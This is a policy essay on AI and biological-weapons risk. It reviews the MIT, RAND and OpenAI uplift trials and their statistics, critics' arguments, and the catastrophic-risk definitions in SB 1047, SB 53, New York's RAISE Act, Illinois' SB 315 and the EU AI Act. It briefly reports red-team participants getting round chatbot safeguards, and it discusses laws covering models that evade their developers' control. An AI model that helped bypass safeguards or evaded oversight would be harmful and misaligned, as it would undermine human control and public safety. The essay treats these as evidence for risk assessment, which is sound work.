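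The accusers have interests too. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun attacked the companies that sold access to theirs, and Sacks had made his career investing in start-ups. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) describes technology leaders on both sides calling for regulation while lobbying for rules that suited them. Dismissing every argument made by someone with an interest would exclude almost everyone in this dispute.

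Companies' responses to specific proposals are a better test of their motives. The largest developers did not welcome most serious proposals, although they should have if they simply wanted costly rules that they could afford and start-ups couldn't. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured licences for the most capable models, but a month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic gave it qualified support, though only after legislators had weakened it.

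This record is evidence against the claim that companies planned together to shut out rivals through expensive safety laws. It fits better with the view that they support regulation in general but oppose rules that would bind them soon. Anthropic is a partial exception, which is presumably why Sacks singled it out.

A rule's design also shows whom it burdens. The main computing threshold in Biden's reporting duty was so high that in 2023 only a handful of rich companies could consider reaching it, so it spared almost every start-up. Such thresholds don't entirely remove the worry about burdening start-ups, because computing gets cheaper and new companies grow large enough to reach them.

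By July 2026 the heads of several companies had published competing plans. Hassabis proposed a federally supervised, industry-funded body to test models before release, and Amodei wanted compulsory tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Amodei also wanted tighter controls on distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. These controls would protect Anthropic's products from imitation, whatever their security benefits.

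Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in AI, organised a letter in support of open models. OpenAI and Google signed it, which doesn't fit Ng's picture of companies trying to kill open source, although signing a letter commits them to little. The worry about regulatory capture is more plausible for a certification process like the one Hassabis described. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it, while start-ups and open-source developers don't.

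Another, simpler suspicion is that the warnings are advertising. A company that calls its next model dangerous is also calling it powerful, and investors may notice only the claim of power. The warnings could well have this effect. But advertising doesn't easily explain why Bengio, an academic with no model to sell, gives them, or why companies would make statements that invite regulation and lawsuits.

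Both suspicions are good reasons to discount what a company says about unpublished tests of its own models. They matter much less once the evidence is public. The design and numbers of the 153-person laboratory trial, for example, are public, and its result would do little to help someone trying to promote fear.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

In June 2023 the journal Nature told people in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American that year. In their view, AI was already doing demonstrable harm, for instance through biased decisions, and speculation about the end of humanity diverted attention from it. The diversion also suited technology companies, since a rule against a future catastrophe costs them less today than a rule against a product they already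 sell.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and replies that the bigger a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it deserves serious attention. This is a good reason not to drop the subject, but it doesn't show how much attention is enough, so it doesn't settle whether present harms were getting too little.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people actually get distracted. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the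 style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column corrects for this. Values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

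| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
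| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. The only result that suggests distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just misses significance after correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. That experiment's uncorrected p-value implies an interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a true drop of 0.42 unlikely for that sample. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

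That is fairly good evidence of how a few headlines affect people's opinions right after they read them. But the charge was mostly about Congress, newspapers and research funders, whose time and money are limited. A committee that spends a week on viruses can't spend the same week on biased hiring software, whereas a survey participant can rate both as serious dangers. The participants were also members of an online panel, and reading five headlines is much weaker exposure than years of coverage. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

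Warnings about extinction may also be too weak to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, report from their own message tests that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction.

The policy record is mixed. Biden's executive order dealt at length with bias, privacy and fairness, and the Bletchley Declaration at least listed them among the issues to address. But Biden's new reporting duty for developers concerned dangerous capabilities, while he left most of the work on bias to federal agencies. Someone who believes that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms could fairly cite that difference. That argument is about priorities, though, and would apply even if every warning about biology were correct.

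### AI as a normal technology

Other sceptics dispute the claims rather than the motives of those making them. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges each step in the argument from self-improving AI to superintelligence to human extinction. His objections concern loss of control, so someone could accept them all and still worry about a person using a chatbot to help carry out a poisoning.

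Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, address misuse in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, even when the technology improves quickly. In their view, people would keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits, liability and regulation.

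Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because harm depends on context that a model often lacks. A model that writes a polite email to a company's staff can't determine whether the sender is a manager or a fraudster. They therefore argue that the main defences should come at later stages of an attack, in the email filters and browsers that would stop the fraud whoever wrote the text. They also oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies. In their view this concentrates power and fails as soon as one capable model gets out, so governments should instead make society more resilient, partly by giving defenders good AI tools.

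For biology, this approach favours measures such as synthesis screening and pandemic preparation, which people who fear AI-assisted weapons mostly want as well. The disagreement is over whether these measures are enough without strong safeguards on the models. Email filters improve because fraudsters attack them millions of times a day and most failures do little harm. Defences against an engineered disease would rarely be tested this way, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute while the disease spreads. The point about context also has an exception, since some users tell the chatbot what they intend to do, and then the company that runs it may be the only one able to notice.

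## The first tests of whether chatbots help with biological weapons, 2023 and 2024

Three published tests, which outsiders could check, dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. The first alarmed people and the next two reassured them, each rather more than the evidence justified.

### An hour with chatbots at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an MIT classroom exercise held that spring to find out whether chatbots would help people without scientific training to cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four students and instructors, none with graduate-level training in the sciences, had one hour with GPT-4, Bard and other chatbots. The article is based on what each group reported finding, and nobody scored the answers.

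The chatbots answered most of the questions, and one group received no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

The exercise had no comparison group limited to the internet, so it couldn't measure uplift. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it hard to say how much the chatbots contributed even within that hour. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, called it an open question whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching this material. It said they might become better because a chatbot can point out things the user didn't know to ask about.

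The exercise is reasonable evidence that chatbots would answer dangerous questions, since testing that requires no comparison group. The safeguards of early 2023 were weak. But the students did no laboratory work, and how impressed they were with the answers is a poor guide to how far they would have got.

Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They called their work a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers* nevertheless said the students had shown they "could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour". The students had designed nothing, and the chatbots had mostly directed them to published research.

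### RAND's attack-planning exercise

RAND added the missing comparison between planning with and without a chatbot. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether chatbots available in summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew chatbots.

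Four specialists in biology and four in security rated the finished plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the ratings for biological feasibility, $B$, and operational feasibility, $O$, into a viability score:

$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

This penalises plans with uneven ratings. A plan rated 3 on both counts scores 3, whereas one rated 5 and 1 scores only 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

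| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than the teams without one. This was a null result, because with a p-value of 0.64, chance could easily explain the gap.

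RAND's study found no significant effect from chatbots, but it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Teams with the same chatbot scored from 2.37 to 5.11, so the people and the scenario probably mattered more than the software, and four teams are too few to average out such differences. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would be substantial, lifting the average plan from the border between RAND's "untenable" and "problematic" categories to clearly "problematic". Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could detect a difference of about 1 point, but a true difference of that size would have reached significance only about half the time.

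The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. Chatbot A refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google, and RAND didn't test any model without safeguards. One team using chatbot B said it had been getting the information it needed, but then produced the worst plan of the 12. This is a good reason to distrust exercises that rely on users' own reports, like the one at MIT.

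RAND also ran three extra teams with chatbots. Two had little experience of either biology or chatbots, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. They were the closest to novices in the study, but RAND had no similar team limited to the internet, so their scores don't show whether the chatbots helped them. The third team was skilled at getting round safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, apparently because its members read the scientific literature carefully. The judges also scored its plan without the round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar deduction would have put it below the best of the ordinary teams.

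RAND's publicity changed more than its evidence did. In October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his executive order, RAND's newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) introduced a preliminary report by suggesting that groups whose attacks had once failed for lack of knowledge might now succeed. In January 2024, a press release for the final report announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by such groups. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this may overstate the findings, since the study tested only planning. The report itself was more careful, stating that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The finding of no increased risk also fits poorly with the suspicion that RAND's donors were paying it to raise alarm.

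### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

A few days later OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet alone. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet.

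Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for the experts and 0.41 points higher for the students. People with GPT-4 were no faster and no more inventive. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

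Whether 0.88 counts as significant depends on how many questions the trial was asking. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect at all and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 92% ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, that gives

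$$\frac{0.05}{50} = 0.001$$

A significance threshold of 0.001 guards well against false alarms, but it makes real effects very hard to detect in a small trial. Suppose that GPT-4 really raises experts' scores by 0.88 points, as the averages suggest, and that scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure). With 25 people in each group, a test would detect the gain about 45% of the time at the usual threshold and about 5% of the time at 0.001. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, OpenAI would have needed about 65 people in each group at the usual threshold and about 160 at 0.001. On these assumptions, the trial would probably have missed a real gain of this size.

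OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the footnote's reasoning "extremely dubious". He argued that the study had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and so didn't need to correct for dozens of others. He has a point, since the correction treats the main question as one among many, but such corrections are meant to prevent researchers from picking out the most striking measure after seeing the data. Researchers can avoid this dispute by naming one main measure before they start.

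A statistically significant result wouldn't have shown that GPT-4 was dangerous either, because OpenAI said it didn't know how large a gain would matter. It was also surprised by how much dangerous material was already online, and suspected that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was a greater obstacle than a lack of information.

The students' smaller gain is hard to interpret too. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The experts may therefore have gained more because they asked better questions, because their model answered more of them, or by chance.

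Reporters made the numbers look more precise than they were. Gizmodo reported a rise of 0.88 points on a 10-point scale as an "8.8% increase in accuracy", but 8.8% is the rise as a share of the whole scale, not the improvement over experts without GPT-4. If those experts had averaged 5, the improvement would be about 18%. The scale was also uneven, because someone who missed an early step could get no credit for later ones.

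Semafor also quoted Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI, under pressure from policymakers, wanted to ease concerns about its models. A few months earlier, critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but it also published the footnote its critics used against it.

### The sceptical review and the newer models

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) was the fullest sceptical review of the published evidence, and found that it didn't support the popular concern. Four of the 13 authors were at Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models, and most of the others worked at universities.

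Peppin and colleagues argued that the studies comparing a chatbot with the internet had found no clear gain, and that even a clear gain in information would help only with an early stage of an attack. They knew of no study that had measured how better information affects success at the later stages. History gives their argument some support, since Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years.

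The review also covers specialised AI tools that design proteins or predict the effects of genetic changes. Peppin and colleagues thought these tools were still too unreliable and required too much expertise to be of much use to anyone except states and other sophisticated groups. They expected the tools to improve slowly and unevenly because biological data is expensive to produce.

The point about later stages is strong, but the statistical point is weaker than the review suggests. According to a caption in the review, every study with an internet comparison found a "non-significant increase in risk". But RAND had found a slight decrease, and the review's own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result for Claude 3, a "minor uplift", as unclear. The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three of those studies, so they aren't fully independent. More importantly, small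 trials that find no significant gain can't establish that chatbots don't "meaningfully increase" the risk.

Peppin and colleagues might reply that the burden of proof is on those who raise the alarm, and they quote Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. OpenAI suggested almost the opposite standard for safety tests, because missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. This disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. A government can reasonably take a cheap precaution on less evidence than Sagan's rule requires for believing a claim.

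The review concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible.

RAND and OpenAI had tested models from mid-2023, but more capable ones soon followed. By the time the review appeared, OpenAI had reported that its newer model o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though the company still thought that non-experts would lack the laboratory skills. Fortune (2025) reported that, in June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its own safety rules.

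RAND itself published a paper with a much more worrying conclusion. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users, because the models had given accurate instructions for a difficult laboratory test case. This is better evidence than the MIT exercise that models know the material, but it doesn't measure uplift either.

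Newer models make the early null results much less reassuring, but evidence of uplift required new trials. Those trials later found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, but no clear gain in the laboratory.

### The studies in Washington

Politicians acted before the statistics were available. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the MIT article, Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two bills on AI and public health. Senator Markey's office (2023) presented them as a response to "increasing warnings" that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons. A later release from his office cited the MIT exercise as a study, conducted by students, that "found" chatbots can help people without laboratory training develop dangerous viruses. In fact, the students were participants, and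 no one in the exercise had developed anything. The 2023 bills were more cautious than that description. They mainly directed health officials to assess the risk, which is a sensible response to weak evidence.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, concluded in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of a bioweapon "at this time", because they provide no information beyond what is already on the internet. Peppin and colleagues quoted this alongside the RAND and OpenAI results to support the sceptical view. But a chatbot could help a novice without revealing anything new, and neither trial had compared complete novices using a chatbot with a similar group using only the internet.

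## How mass deaths were written into AI laws, 2024 to 2026

Biden's executive order listed the abilities that made a model dangerous, but it set no death threshold and mostly required companies to report. State legislators who wanted companies to prevent mass-casualty harm had to define that harm precisely enough for companies to test for it and courts to recognise it. California went first with SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024.

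### California's first attempt

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), concerns "critical harm" that a model causes or "materially enables". It covers:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that results in mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries them out or gives precise instructions and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
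- conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with the same minimum results
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill doesn't define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether, say, 10 deaths were enough.

Legislators also had to address the objection that chatbots only repeat public information. An early version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, tested for uplift by requiring that the harm be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final version excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The early test is closer to what researchers try to measure, but developers would have needed to know how well attackers do without a model, and nobody had good figures for that in 2024. The final test is easier to apply,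 but it can miss real uplift, such as when a chatbot explains a published paper to someone who couldn't have understood it alone.

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. Before training, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused death or injury, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For the cheapest model under the bill, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

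The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, by 41 votes to 9 according to Fortune (2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Its opponents included the large developers, venture capitalists and several Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi.

Each side commissioned polling on the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. Roughly 60% to 70% of Californians supported the bill in the institute's three polls that summer. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had its pollster describe a new state agency, fines of potentially tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups that disobeyed bureaucrats, and companies leaving the state. Given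 that description, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

The Chamber's description was misleading, because few small start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model. The Institute's was more accurate but also one-sided, since it mentioned no costs and hardly anyone opposes "appropriate precautions". Most respondents had probably heard little about SB 1047 before being polled, so their answers are better evidence of how each description influenced them than of settled opinion on the bill.

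Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on large models even for basic uses.

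Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, and Biden's order had used a much lower computing threshold for models trained on DNA. That danger is a reason to cover more models, but the law Newsom signed a year later kept the $10^{26}$ threshold and exempted smaller companies from most of its duties.

### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country.

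The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces "mass casualties" with a number. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

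- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

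Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. It requires a company to set thresholds but lets the company decide what they are and what happens when a model reaches them. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore comply quite easily, although it would have to publish the framework for critics to read.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes that version as closely tracking California's law. According to JD Supra, the original allowed penalties of $10 million and then $30 million. The amended version cut both by 90%. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations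 (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators also left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but it is stricter in some respects. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with a new state office and help pay for it.

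Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify these yearly independent audits as the main difference between SB 315 and the other two laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. They get access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of their report.

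These protections are sensible, but the auditor's job is to check whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether that framework is strong enough. The law firm Akerman considers SB 315 important because it is "intentionally modest" and could become a route to a national standard.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, defines "systemic risk" broadly, as large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets no threshold for deaths. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

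The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how to do this and names four risks that developers must always examine: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act. A single death can be enough to require an incident report.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | EU AI Act and Code |
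|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 50 in one incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No number |
| Money threshold | $500 million, except for CBRN weapons | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None |
| Routes | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model; comparable harms | Expert-level CBRN help; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation |
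| Developers covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in training | Over $10^{26}$ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no unreasonably risky release | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 15 days | As SB 53, but report in 72 hours and register | As New York, plus a yearly audit | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
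| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The penalties differ far more than the definitions. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $600 million, whereas California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. The Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, a version from before final passage.

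### Sixty deaths under the American definitions

If an attacker killed 60 people after a frontier model gave expert-level help, the death toll would be above the threshold in all three state laws, but whether the event counted would depend on the kind of attack. The table applies the laws' definitions to six versions of the attack.

| How the 60 people died | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
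|---|---|---|
| A chemical weapon, with advice that wasn't public | Very probably counts | Counts |
| A chemical weapon, with advice that was easy to find in similar form | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| A shooting that the model helped to plan | Arguably counts | Probably doesn't count |
| A person's cyberattack on a hospital, using the model's precise instructions | Very probably counts | Probably doesn't count |
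| A cyberattack on a hospital by the model, with no human oversight | Very probably counts | Counts |
| Two unconnected chemical attacks, each killing 30 | May count | Doesn't count |

The shooting is the most surprising case. Guns aren't CBRN weapons, and a shooter's actions are under the shooter's own control, which is human control. A lawyer could argue that the model's advice was itself unsupervised conduct, and that a human who knowingly gave the same advice would be guilty of murder as an accomplice. That argument is harder to make because SB 1047 expressly mentioned "aiding and abetting" and the later laws don't. SB 1047 also covered precise instructions for a cyberattack, whereas the later laws cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful oversight. The enacted laws therefore mostly leave out the misuse of AI for shootings and cyberattacks.

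The exclusion for public information could also matter a lot. California's version applies if the information was publicly available "in a substantially similar form". If the attacker would have had to piece it together from 20 technical papers, a court might decide that a clear set of answers from a chatbot was not substantially similar. The developer would presumably argue that every fact was already public.

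Even when all 60 deaths count, the developer doesn't automatically owe anything under the state laws. It must report the incident, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it fails to report, misleads people about the risk or breaks its own framework. Families can't sue under these laws, though they may have claims under negligence or product-liability law. The reporting threshold is lower for some events. A developer must report even one death caused by a model that escapes control, but it probably doesn't have to report a shooting that killed 60 people after a chatbot helped the shooter.

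### Arbitrary numbers, causation and blame

Critics can argue that the thresholds are arbitrary, since a catastrophe that kills 51 people isn't different in kind from one that kills 50. The number in SB 53 also changed during drafting. An earlier version set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law lowered it to more than 50 but kept the $1 billion figure.

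Any numerical limit has this problem, but it matters little here because companies have to assess risks in advance. Nobody can predict whether a chemical attack would kill 45 people or 55, and a model that could help someone start an epidemic would exceed any limit legislators might have chosen. The computing threshold is more worrying because it determines which companies have any duties, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, but SB 53 does require a state agency to recommend updates to the threshold every year.

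Causation is a more serious difficulty. In the invented trial from the beginning, 5 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone and 7 in 100 with a model as well. If one of those 7 had committed an attack, the chance that the model made the difference would be roughly

$$\frac{7-5}{7} \approx 29\%$$

Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. On these figures, a claimant who had to prove that the attack would have failed without the model would lose. The chance of that would pass 50% only if the model more than doubled the attack's success rate. The 153-person laboratory trial did not settle whether models do that, because its results were consistent with both no benefit and a success rate more than twice as high.

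Legislators responded by using looser terms. SB 1047 required only that a model "materially enabled" the harm, and SB 53 required only that it "materially contribute". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's bill at one point set a stricter test, requiring that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions.

The enacted laws also avoid much of the problem of proving causation by imposing duties before anyone gets hurt. A prosecutor can show that a company ignored its own framework without proving who caused a death. But causation still matters when a company decides whether it must report an attack, because it must first judge whether its model materially contributed. The company also holds the chat records, so outsiders will often be unable to check that judgement.

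The objection that developers shouldn't be held responsible for what users do had the most influence on the later laws. Andrew Ng argued that governments should regulate harmful applications of AI and leave the general technology alone, much as nobody blames the maker of an electric motor for what someone builds with it. The objection is strongest for open models, whose developers can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

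Supporters of SB 1047 replied that it required only reasonable care. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers didn't have to prove anything or "fully prevent all harms". Under that standard, a developer that had tested properly and taken sensible precautions would not have been at fault just because someone misused its model. This is a good answer for a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts. It is less reassuring for developers who release their models openly, because a court might decide that reasonable care meant not releasing the model at all.

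The later laws largely conceded this point. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, goes much further. A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol. The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a CBRN weapon or from certain crimes by an unsupervised model. A negligent developer could therefore be liable for a chemical attack that killed 60 people but not for one that killed 100. Limiting liability only for the worst disasters is hard to justify, unless the aim is to protect companies from claims large enough to bankrupt them.

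### Federal attempts to override the states

The main federal objection to state AI laws is that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. In March 2026 the White House released a policy framework in which it asked Congress to pass a national law overriding state rules.

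A president can't cancel a state law by order. That takes a federal statute overriding the law or a court ruling that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order didn't stop New York or Illinois either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following summer. Capitol News Illinois reported his complaint that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation.

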